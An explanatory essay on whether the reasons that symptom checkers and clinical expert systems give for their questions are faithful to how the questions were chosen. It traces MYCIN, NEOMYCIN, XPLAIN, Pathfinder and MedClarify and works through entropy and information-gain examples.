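# Why is it asking me this? Faithful explanations of the questions automated clinical systems put to patients

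## What a patient is asking when they ask "why do you want to know?"

Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician or a patient decide about diagnosis, urgency or treatment. Much of it serves hospital staff, as alerts, reminders and order sets, but *The Basics*, a US government primer, also counts patients among the users of decision support. A symptom checker is decision support made for patients. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a layperson enters symptoms, often on a phone, and gets back a list of likely diagnoses, advice on whether to seek care, or both. Chatbots built on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, can now hold a similar conversation in free text.

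Some of these tools show a reason when they ask a patient a question. A patient who reads that reason will normally assume it is why the software asked. Whether they are right depends on how the software chose the question and where the wording of the reason came from.

### How an automated interview runs

A 67-year-old opens a symptom checker and types that they have a new headache. The program uses this complaint and any details it collected at sign-in, such as age and sex, to form a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions still under consideration, often with a probability for each. Here the list might include tension headache, migraine and giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of large arteries, including some that supply the head. The program then picks a question to ask, such as "Does your scalp hurt when you comb your hair?" It uses the patient's answer to revise the list, then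 picks another question.

*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn as a choice between asking about something new and committing to a diagnosis. A stopping rule determines when to commit. The rule may be a cap on the number of questions, a comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of asking one more, or, in *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026), a judgement that the evidence is sufficient.

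Some tools don't keep an explicit list. A fixed questionnaire goes through its questions in order, and a chatbot may have no record except the conversation so far. A doctor does something similar in a consultation but, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues point out, can also see and examine the patient. The software has only what the patient enters, so its choice of questions matters a lot.

### Three answers to "why?"

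Suppose the patient taps a "why?" button beside the question about combing, and the screen shows this:

> Pain when combing your hair can be a sign of inflamed arteries. We ask because you are over 50 and your headache is new. We use your answer to decide how soon you should see a doctor.

The sentence about arteries gives the question's medical purpose, which is what an answer can show no matter which system or doctor asks. A textbook can confirm it. *Giant Cell Arteritis*, Villa-Forte's entry in the Merck Manual, says that touching the scalp or combing the hair may cause scalp pain, and that doctors suspect the disease in people over 50 who develop a new type of headache or a tender scalp. The disease can cause permanent blindness, so doctors start treatment when they suspect it.

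The sentence about age gives the selection reason, which is why the system chose to ask this question now over others. That is a fact about the program, so no medical book can confirm it. Perhaps the program calculated that this question would narrow the differential most. Perhaps a developer wrote a rule to ask everyone over 50 with a new headache about scalp pain because it is a red flag, a symptom worth asking about because it may signal an emergency, even if one is unlikely. Or perhaps this is the sixth of twelve questions that every patient gets. Zhou and colleagues note that designers disagree about what makes a question valuable, with some aiming to reduce uncertainty and others to improve the decision that follows. Two products can therefore ask the same patient the same question for different selection reasons.

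The last sentence on the screen is about how the answer will be used. A patient wondering whether to fetch a comb may care about this most.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why". It can mean "how come?", a request for the process that produced something, or "what for?", a request for its purpose. The selection reason answers "how come?". The medical purpose answers "what for?" about the question in general, and the use of the answer answers it for this patient.

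Any of the three sentences on the screen can be false while the other two are true. If the program asks every headache patient the same twelve questions, the patient's age has nothing to do with the question, though the medical claim is still correct and the answer still affects the advice. If the program does use the rule for over-50s but recommends a same-day appointment to everyone who meets it, whatever they report about their scalp, the question comes from the rule but the answer doesn't affect the advice as promised. The medical claim alone would be false if the developers had mistakenly entered scalp pain as a sign that someone needs new glasses, and the screen repeated it. The program would still be asking for the reason shown and using the answer as promised.

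The medical reason given for a question can also be true when stated modestly and false when stated more strongly. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests*, van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of patients whom doctors already suspected of having giant cell arteritis. They found that scalp tenderness was a poor guide to who had the disease, and that jaw pain on chewing was a better one. A system that asks about scalp tenderness can therefore truthfully say that it can be a sign of the disease, but not that the answer will show whether the patient has it.

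### Why this question and not another

The selection reason involves a comparison, and many philosophers think that most "why" questions do. David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the trip, but it doesn't answer the question because it would equally have helped cause a trip to Oxford. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and what might have happened instead the "foil". People usually leave the foil unspoken and trust the listener to guess it.

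"Because you have a headache" fails to explain the combing question in the same way as the trains, since the headache would have been just as much a cause of a question about bright light or a recent fall. "To rule out something serious" also fails, because nearly every question the program could have asked has a medical purpose. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that the answer cite a causal difference between the fact and the foil. For the program, that difference would be something that favoured the combing question over its rivals, such as a higher score.

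The relevant difference depends on the alternative (the foil) the patient has in mind. "Because you are over 50" is a good reply if they are wondering why their 30-year-old daughter, who used the same program last month, never saw this question. It is a bad reply if they want to know why the program asked about their hair before their eyesight, since their age may have favoured both questions. A patient who is tired of answering wants to know why there is another question at all.

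Some philosophers dispute that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports David-Hillel Ruben's doubts, and Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that a curious person may want the plain history of an event without comparing it to an alternative. A patient may be curious in that way too, but the selection reason is contrastive by definition.

Lewis also concludes that when a random process produces one outcome, its causes can be described, but nothing explains why that outcome occurred rather than the other. If two questions tie and the program picks one at random, it can truthfully report the tie, but any medical reason it gave for asking about the comb rather than the bright light would be invented.

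*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to symptom checkers, but to explain the diagnosis at the end of the interview rather than the questions. The program chooses each question before it has the answer, so a true reason for the choice can draw only on what the program had at that moment. Once the patient has said yes, "we suspected your arteries" sounds right even if arteritis was near the bottom of the program's list when it chose the question. The foils also differ, because the alternatives to a diagnosis are other diseases, while the alternatives to a question are other questions or ending the interview. Evidence that favours arteritis over migraine does not explain why the program asked about the scalp before the jaw, since both questions bear on arteritis.

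An explanation of a question can also change the answer, because the patient reads it before replying. Someone who has just read that a sore scalp can precede blindness may press on their head until it hurts, or may say no because they dread the hospital. Designers can use this influence deliberately. *DiagLink* (2026) describes an interview system that puts a short statement of purpose before sensitive questions to reduce discomfort, and never shows patients its diagnostic hypotheses. Stating a medical purpose may be enough to do this. Woodcock and colleagues observe that the maker of a symptom checker wants explanations to build enough trust for people to follow the advice, while the patient wants to know what is wrong. Miller points out that if the aim is trust, a convincing explanation may serve better than the true cause.

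### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the two qualities plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on software that processes language. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. A faithful explanation of a question to a patient correctly reports what caused the system to ask it.

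An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse is also true. "Because you are over 50 and your headache is new" would satisfy most doctors, but it is unfaithful if the program is working through a fixed list. The faithful answer would then be "Because this is question six of twelve", which would disappoint a patient who expected medical reasoning.

People therefore cannot establish that explanations are faithful by reading and rating them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges measure plausibility, because anyone who already understood the system would not need the explanation. Physicians who approve every reason on the screen have checked only that the reasons make medical sense. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either, because an explanation can be useful without describing how the system works.

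A faithful explanation matters even if the medicine is sound. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Why Did the System Ask a Question?*, gives several reasons for a system to explain its questions. Explanations raise the user's confidence, teach the user something, and help the designer cut needless questions. They also help expose faults, since an irrelevant question usually points to a deeper problem. A plausible remark is enough to raise confidence, but if a bug produced the question about combing, a sensible sentence about arteries makes the bug harder to notice.

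### Causal accounts and post-hoc rationales

Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A causal account of a question therefore cites something that led the program to ask it. A post-hoc rationale is a reason that a person or program composes after the question has been chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces one for each of a model's decisions. Because it learns to write what a person might write, its explanations are likely to be plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Miller describes a related kind of account, the justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it.

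A post-hoc rationale can be true. Lewis's list of ways to explain badly includes giving information that is correct "but not thanks to the explainer", who had no good reason to believe it. For example, a chatbot might write "because you are over 50" when age was in fact the deciding factor, but this explanation is faithful only by luck if the chatbot would have written the same words had age played no part. A rationale written afterwards can also be well grounded, if the program composes it from an accurate log of its own calculation.

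One way to check is a counterfactual test, which changes the factor that the reason cites to see whether the system's behaviour changes as the reason implies. For example, a tester could give the program the same conversation with the age set to 30. The claim about age gains support if the combing question disappears or comes later, and becomes doubtful if the question comes at the same point. An ablation removes the information altogether, here by leaving the age blank. The test draws on an account of causation that Miller sets out, in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same approach for language software, where researchers erase the words that an explanation marks as most relevant and expect the decision to change.

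The test can miss the real reason for a question when a second rule would also trigger it. Suppose the program has one rule for patients over 50 and a backup rule for anyone whose headache is new. If a tester removes the patient's age, the backup rule still triggers the question, even though the age rule triggered it in the original conversation. Changing both factors together would reveal this, but the tester would have to think of trying it.

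A faithful explanation can also leave out a great deal. Lewis says that causal histories are enormous, so any answer to a "why" question is partial, and a correct one may give very little of the history. "Because you are over 50" omits the patient's other answers and the scores of the questions the system didn't choose. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that an explanation of a model approximates its process and so loses information, and that almost all explanations would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They would instead grade faithfulness by degree.

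More detail does not always help. A program that printed its probabilities for two hundred conditions, before and after each possible reply about the comb, might satisfy an engineer without helping the 67-year-old understand why it asked. Lewis counts giving people more information than they can handle as another way of explaining badly. Miller goes further and holds that showing a layperson the chain of causes inside a system does not amount to giving them an explanation.

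## MYCIN: answering "WHY" with the rule that produced the question

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, could show part of what caused it to ask a question. If the physician typed WHY instead of answering, the program printed the medical rule it was trying to apply. Its developers also described in detail how it chose its questions, so readers can compare the printed reason with the mechanism.

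### How a rule leads to a question

MYCIN held most of its medical judgement in about 500 if-then rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one that applies when a laboratory has grown an organism from a patient's sample. If the organism is gram-negative (a result on a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

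MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and working back to the facts needed to settle it. Suppose the goal was to identify the organism. The program retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and tried them in turn, checking each rule's conditions. When it couldn't evaluate a condition, such as whether the organism was anaerobic, finding that out became a subgoal, and the program retrieved the rules that might settle it. If those rules failed, it asked the physician. If the physician didn't know, it ignored the original rule and went on to the next.

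For some facts, MYCIN asked the physician before trying its rules. For example, it asked whether the laboratory had already identified an organism before trying to infer the identity. To avoid some questions, it checked each rule before trying it and discarded any with a clause already known to be false. It also looked for facts that followed with certainty from those it had, which van Melle says spared the physician "silly" questions.

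### From RULE to WHY

The WHY command began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN group. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At a weekly meeting, the group agreed that showing the rule in English would partly justify the system's question to a physician. They gave each building block of the rules an English phrase, and by 1973 a user who typed RULE saw the rule in English.

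Randall Davis, who was starting work on his thesis program TEIRESIAS, renamed the command WHY and had it use a record called the history tree. Each node of the tree is a goal, stored with the questions and rules that MYCIN used to pursue it. Typing WHY again moves up the tree to the goal that the current one serves, and a user who keeps typing it eventually reaches the top. Davis also added HOW, which goes down the branches to show how the program established a fact or how it would try to.

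*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) prints part of a consultation in which a physician uses both commands. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN restates this as a question about why it is important to find out, then replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The display ends with the rule's number, 37.

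The physician types WHY again to learn why the category matters. MYCIN moves up to the goal of identifying the organism and prints Rule 3. It has already established that the blood sample came from a normally sterile source. If the organism also matches a member of the category in its need for oxygen, there is strong evidence (0.9) that the organism is that member.

The physician then asks HOW MYCIN established the facts. It used Rule 27 to conclude that the organism is facultative, with 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When asked how it established that the organism is gram-negative, the program replies "You said so" and cites question 11.

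Rule 37 shows the physician only what follows if the infection came from outside the hospital. If the patient caught it in hospital, the rule fails, and the physician would have to look at other rules to learn what MYCIN concludes.

### Why the answer is faithful

According to the group's retrospective, every question in the 1973 version of MYCIN came from a rule the program was considering. WHY translates the same LISP rule that the program is executing. Scott and colleagues explain that the rules use a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for translating it into English. The program assembles its answer from those templates, not from a sentence someone wrote for question 15. If a developer deleted the clause about hospitals from Rule 37, the rule would stop prompting the question and the clause would disappear from the explanation.

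The list of known facts also lets a physician predict the result of a counterfactual test. If the laboratory had reported a round organism instead of a rod, MYCIN would have discarded Rule 37 before trying it, and that rule could not have prompted question 15. As with the two headache rules, another rule could still have prompted the question, and WHY cites only the rule that MYCIN is trying. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues print, six rules could have used the same fact, namely whether an organism was a contaminant that had got into the sample by accident.

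Not every question fits the 1973 description. Van Melle's sample consultation opens by collecting the patient's name, sex and age as background data, before the program has an organism to reason about. Davis's WHY also gave an incomplete answer. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) points out that MYCIN asked either because no rule had supplied the fact or because it always asked for that kind of fact first. WHY skipped this step and went straight to the medical rule, though most users would have found the step uninformative.

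Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial expert-system shells, ready-made software for building programs like MYCIN, adopted explanations based on a trace of the rules. To explain the rules themselves, most shells used canned text, which a developer writes in advance. Canned text has no built-in connection to what the program does, so if a developer changes a rule but not its text, users see an explanation of the old rule. The same problem can affect the reasons that commercial symptom checkers give today.

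### What the printed rule leaves out

William Clancey discovered the limits of WHY when he tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. The explanations did little for students, even though the rules had seemed like ready-made teaching material. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* traces much of the trouble to knowledge that the people who wrote the rules had used but never recorded.

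One of his examples is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule contains only the age limit and the prohibition. MYCIN can apply it correctly without the reason. A doctor who knows the reason can also tell when to break the rule, because stained teeth matter less than an infection that might kill the child. The rule behind question 15 also omits its reason. Under rule 37, catching an infection outside hospital counts as evidence for one family of bacteria, which gives the question a medical purpose, but the physician has to know why the place of infection matters.

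Clancey found that physicians often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed, and that they gave their reasons slowly and tentatively. Some well-known medical reasons are wrong. For example, teachers long told students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Biological research has discredited this explanation, though Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid.

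The order of the clauses in a rule can also affect what MYCIN asks. Clancey illustrates this with Rule 535, which in plain English is:

> If the infection to be treated is meningitis,
> and there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause,
> and the meningitis is bacterial,
> and the patient is over 17,
> and the patient is an alcoholic,
> then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

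The age clause is there to control whether the program asks about alcohol. The rule assumes that a patient who isn't an adult isn't an alcoholic. Clancey calls this a screening clause. For a nine-year-old, the age clause fails and the program never reaches the clause about alcohol. Swapping the two clauses would not change the rule's conclusion for any patient, because both must be true. But a program that checked the clauses strictly in order would then ask about the nine-year-old's drinking before checking their age.

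MYCIN had a second safeguard in this case. It asked for the patient's age near the start and discarded rules with a clause already known to be false, so it would have skipped the question for the child whichever clause came first. Clause order matters more when the program doesn't yet have the fact that could rule a question out. In a consultation that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks whether the patient has ever had surgery and, after a yes, whether the patient has had neurosurgery. If a rule listed those clauses in the opposite order, MYCIN would ask the physician about neurosurgery first.

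Suppose the physician treating the 50-year-old types WHY at the question about alcohol. In the format of the earlier example, MYCIN would list the patient's age among the established facts, next to the bacterial meningitis, and then show what conclusion alcoholism would support. The display would not mark age as the condition for asking the question. A physician could easily mistake age for medical evidence and conclude that being over 17 makes these bacteria more likely.

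Clancey wrote a program that supplied the medical argument instead. It explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the steps of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that they are more susceptible to infection. The program first removed screening clauses, such as the one about age, because they play no part in the medical argument. Its explanation therefore describes the question's medical purpose better but leaves out part of the reason MYCIN selected the question.

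MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which the developers had entered them. Rule 543 concerns corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the body's defences against infection. If rules 535 and 543 both apply, the truthful answer to "why ask about alcohol before steroids?" is that 535 is a smaller number than 543. WHY could not give this answer because MYCIN always interpreted it as "how is this information useful?", and Davis acknowledged that the system lacked the knowledge to answer other versions of the question.

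### Programs that could explain more

Davis partly remedied the arbitrary order by writing meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try first. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule had MYCIN try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention another group of bacteria. Clancey objected that the principle behind this preference, to consider common causes first, was still missing, so the program could follow the preference but couldn't explain it.

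He and his colleagues therefore rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN, with the strategy written separately from the medical knowledge. Hasling and colleagues describe 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding, and 74 metarules for carrying them out, none of which mentions medicine. NEOMYCIN combines them with its medical knowledge during the consultation and logs what it does. When the user types WHY, it reports the task it is working on and the condition that made the metarule apply.

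In their example, a 42-year-old woman called Mary has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is. If the physician types WHY, it replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received and develop the differential, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. If the physician types WHY again, it replies that it is thoroughly considering recent findings. It gives a more specific reason for asking about fever, which is that it is trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and fever is strongly associated with infection.

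NEOMYCIN later asks whether Mary has been in hospital recently. It asks because it is rounding out the diagnostic information with a general look at her medical history, and some useful general questions remain. An explanation about infections caught in hospital would sound more impressive, but it would not be the reason the program asked.

Clancey reports that this took many hours with the people who originally wrote the rules, working out what each clause was for. NEOMYCIN also chose its questions differently from MYCIN, so its explanations don't reveal a hidden strategy behind MYCIN's numbering. Hasling and colleagues found that they couldn't adequately explain actions still written as ordinary code, and rewrote two of MYCIN's low-level functions as tasks and metarules. The program still couldn't explain why its metarules came in a particular order. In trials, users needed to understand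 the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of the strategy.

William Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) addresses the missing medical justifications. It compares a program like MYCIN to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The program's designers have reasons for each step, but those reasons aren't in the code. Swartout's solution was to have another program, an automatic programmer, write the code and record how it did so.

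He tried this on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The automatic programmer used a domain model, which held facts, and domain principles, which held methods. The facts included that digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and that a high level of calcium in the blood does the same. One method was to anticipate the things that make a patient more sensitive to a drug. The automatic programmer wrote the advice program from these facts and methods, and XPLAIN used the record of that work to justify the program's steps. XPLAIN can then justify a request for the patient's calcium level by explaining that a high level adds to one of the drug's dangerous effects, which is also part of why the code was written to make that request.

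Before building XPLAIN, Swartout ran informal trials in 1979 to learn what people wanted to ask. Medical students and fellows used an earlier version of the digitalis program and asked him their questions aloud. Some wanted to know how the program calculated something, and others why it recommended a change. But some weren't sure what the program was asking. One user, asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, wondered whether "stable" could describe function that was steadily abnormal. Swartout said that it could. A rule or a medical justification would do little to clear up this kind of confusion, and XPLAIN could not handle it.

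Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* addressed a different problem, that the same explanation may be too simple for one reader and too detailed for another. Users of their prototype rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Each concept in the program had a complexity score, and explanations included the concepts whose scores fell between the user's expertise and a level slightly above it. They always included the ends of the causal chain, and could include an important concept regardless of its complexity.

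Their example explains how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. A user at expertise level 3 learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asks about the bone learns which cells break it down and which chemical signal activates them. The short version leaves out steps but keeps the order of the causes, so it can be faithful at a coarser level. The risk of an unfaithful explanation is greater when a rule is too complex for the user, because the program then adds a justification that a developer wrote in advance.

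### What physicians wanted

All of these programs were built for physicians or medical students. MYCIN's users answered on behalf of the patient, who did not see the questions or the reasons. A physician who reads Rule 37 can judge whether it makes sense for a gram-negative rod and supply the medical background the rule lacks, but a patient would have trouble doing either.

The group's retrospective cites a survey of 200 physicians as confirmation that explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable system. Teach and Shortliffe, who reported the survey in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, analysed replies from only 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a 1980 course on medical computing and 61 came from a sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Another 29 respondents were not physicians.

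The physicians rated 15 possible requirements by importance, from −2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions averaged the highest, at 1.42, ahead of being portable and flexible at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert if they could interact with it in the right ways, but would probably reject one that gave dogmatic advice.

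They saw no reason to expect very different results nationwide, but cautioned that they couldn't generalise with certainty because most people in both groups had academic ties. The survey is also limited as evidence about WHY, because it covered physicians' views on explanations of a system's decisions but not of its questions. It had no item on whether an explanation should match the program's actual reasoning. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that systems justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but a post-hoc rationale can also meet that standard.

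## Choosing the question that should reduce uncertainty most: MedClarify

MYCIN asked for whatever its current rule needed next. Other programs score several possible questions against the differential and ask the highest-scoring one, so the program contains the numbers it used to choose that question over the others. MedClarify, which researchers in Munich and Heidelberg introduced in February 2026, works this way. A language model generates the candidate diagnoses, scores them and writes the questions, and a formula picks which question to ask.

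### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If each disease d in a differential D has probability p(d), the entropy is

H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

where Σ means adding up over all the diseases. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when one disease is certain. For a given number of diseases, it is highest when all of them are equally likely.

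The program doesn't know how the patient will answer, so it works out the entropy that each possible answer would leave and averages the results, giving likelier answers more weight. The expected information gain of a question q is the present entropy minus that average:

EIG(q) = H(D) − Σ P(a) H(D | a)

Here P(a) is the chance of answer a, and H(D | a) is the entropy once the program has that answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

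Ideally, a program would compare whole sequences of questions, because two answers can be informative together when neither is alone, but there are usually too many sequences to check. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) explains that builders of expert systems have therefore evaluated each question on its own, as if the user would act immediately after the answer.

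### Two questions about a headache

Suppose a program gives the 67-year-old with the new headache a 0.5 probability of migraine, 0.3 of tension headache and 0.2 of giant cell arteritis, also called temporal arteritis. All the numbers in this example are invented. The entropy of these probabilities is 1.485 bits.

The program can ask whether the patient's scalp is tender or whether light bothers them. The chance of a "yes" to scalp tenderness is 0.1 with migraine or tension headache and 0.6 with arteritis. The chance of a "yes" to light sensitivity is 0.8 with migraine and 0.2 with tension headache or arteritis.

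The overall probability of a "yes" to the scalp question is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of arteritis after a "yes" is 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6. The other values in the table come from the same calculation.

| | Migraine | Tension headache | Giant cell arteritis | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.485 |
| Scalp tender: yes (chance 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.353 |
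| Scalp tender: no (chance 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 1.328 |
| Light bothers: yes (chance 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.916 |
| Light bothers: no (chance 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.499 |

The scalp question would leave an average of 1.333 bits of uncertainty, an information gain of 0.153 bits, while the light question would leave 1.207, a gain of 0.278. A program that maximises expected information gain therefore asks about light.

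If the patient says that light doesn't bother them, the entropy rises slightly, from 1.485 to 1.499 bits. It would still be accurate to tell the patient that the program chose the question to narrow down the possible causes, because the expected gain is an average over both answers.

The light question scores highest because it separates migraine, the most likely cause, from the other two. It can't separate tension headache from arteritis, because patients with either would be equally likely to say "yes". If the program measured only uncertainty about whether the patient has arteritis, the scalp question's gain would stay at 0.153 bits and the light question's would drop to 0.069.

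### Red flags and harm

With these numbers, a program that asks about the scalp first must be using some criterion other than reducing uncertainty most. It might be following the red-flag rule for patients over 50 with a new headache. If the screen then showed "We ask this to narrow down the causes", the explanation would correctly state a medical purpose, because the answer would narrow the causes a little, but it would be false as a selection reason, because the light question would narrow them more.

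A tester could tell the two programs apart by lowering the probability of arteritis to 0.01. The expected gain from the scalp question would fall to about 0.01 bits, so a program that chose by information gain would have almost no reason to ask it, but one that used the red-flag rule still would ask it.

Designers can also build harm into the score, as they did in Pathfinder, a 1980s expert system that helped pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989) report in *Update on the Pathfinder Project* that early versions chose observations by information alone, which treats all diseases as equally serious. Their example is a patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors could cure in 90 percent of cases if they treated it at once. If a pathologist mistook it for a viral infection, the chance of a cure could fall below 20 percent by the time the patient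 came back.

The team therefore asked its pathology expert how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be. For serious errors, he imagined having the disease and the wrong diagnosis, and being offered a magic pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly. The team measured the harm as the risk of death at which he no longer cared whether he took the pill. For minor errors, he named a sum of money, which the team converted to a risk of death at his rate of $20 for a one-in-a-million chance.

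A simpler version of this can reverse the order of the headache questions. Suppose the program must recommend a same-day appointment or care at home. An unnecessary appointment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case of arteritis as 5. If the program asks nothing more, the appointment has an expected harm of 0.8 and care at home has 1.0, so it recommends the appointment.

If the system asks about the scalp first, it can send the patients who say "yes" and keep the others at home, which lowers the expected harm to 0.48. If it asks about light first, it keeps those who say "yes" at home and sends the others, which gives an expected harm of 0.54. The scalp question is now the better choice, and "to decide how soon you should see a doctor" would be a faithful reason for asking it.

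Giving the dangerous disease more weight doesn't always favour the question about it. If a missed case counts as 10 units, the program would recommend the appointment whatever the patient said about their scalp, so only the light question would help, and only a little. At 20 units no answer to either question could change the advice, and the program should stop asking and send the patient to a doctor.

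The weights also depend on whose preferences they represent. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) argue in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* that the preferences should be the patient's, since some people would accept harsh treatment to avoid a small risk of death and others wouldn't. They report that such differences affected the diagnoses Pathfinder recommended but not the observations it asked for, so they used one person's preferences for everyone.

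Training can also lead a system to give weight to serious diseases. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) describes a system that learns which questions to ask from rewards. One reward depends on how many severe diseases are absent from both the system's current differential and the correct one, which encourages the system to rule such diseases out early. No correct differential is available for a real patient, so this reward can only have affected the system during training. The explanation "to rule out something serious" would therefore describe an aim of the training. To find out whether that aim explains a particular question, a tester might have to retrain the system without the reward.

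### How MedClarify picks its question

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn into four steps. In the first, a language model reads the case and lists five specific diseases, each with a confidence score from 0.1 to 1. Wong and colleagues say the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities as long as they rank the diseases sensibly.

The model then writes five candidate questions. For four of them, the prompt asks for a question that would help rule out the leading disease and confirm one of its rivals. The fifth is meant to find diseases that aren't on the list. If migraine led the headache list, the model would write a question to help rule out migraine and confirm arteritis, but none specifically to separate arteritis from tension headache.

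In the third step, the program prompts the model twice about each question, once as if the patient had said "yes" and once as if they had said "no". Each time the model produces a new list of diseases and scores. The program uses the two lists to calculate what Wong and colleagues call diagnostic expected information gain:

DEIG = 0.5 × IG + 0.35 × Div + 0.15 × Con

IG is the fall in entropy, averaged over the two answers. Div measures how different the diseases on the "yes" list are from those on the "no" list. The program looks up each disease's chapter in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A language model estimated in advance how similar the chapters are, for example 0.65 for chapters 1 and 4 and 0.20 for chapters 1 and 5. Div is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of diseases from the two lists. Con is higher when the candidates remain spread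 out, which is meant to keep the program from settling on one disease too early.

The program asks the patient the question with the highest total. In the fourth step, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the answer with the earlier probabilities. Wong and colleagues added this step because a model that scores the diseases afresh each turn tends to focus on a few striking details and lose its earlier inferences. A disease new to the list starts with the average probability of the others. The interview ends after ten questions, or sooner if the leading disease's probability exceeds 0.97 or is more than 0.85 above the next disease's.

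The question with the highest DEIG is not always the one that should reduce uncertainty most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two questions have the same Con, but one has an IG of 0.30 and a Div of 0.40, and the other has an IG of 0.20 and a Div of 0.70. The first two terms add up to 0.29 for the first question and 0.345 for the second, so MedClarify would ask the second, although the first should reduce entropy more. The explanation "We expect this question to reduce our uncertainty most" would then be unfaithful, even though the program computed information gain and used it.

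The IG term also differs from the standard formula because it gives "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are. This hardly matters in the headache example, but it can matter a great deal for rare symptoms. For example, a symptom might occur in one in twenty patients with arteritis and in nobody with migraine or tension headache. A "yes" would confirm arteritis, but only one patient in a hundred would give that answer. The standard expected gain is 0.024 bits. With equal weights it is 0.747 bits, well above the gain for the light question. MedClarify's formula can therefore rank a question about an alarming but unlikely symptom highly, even without a red-flag rule.

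### Testing it on simulated patients

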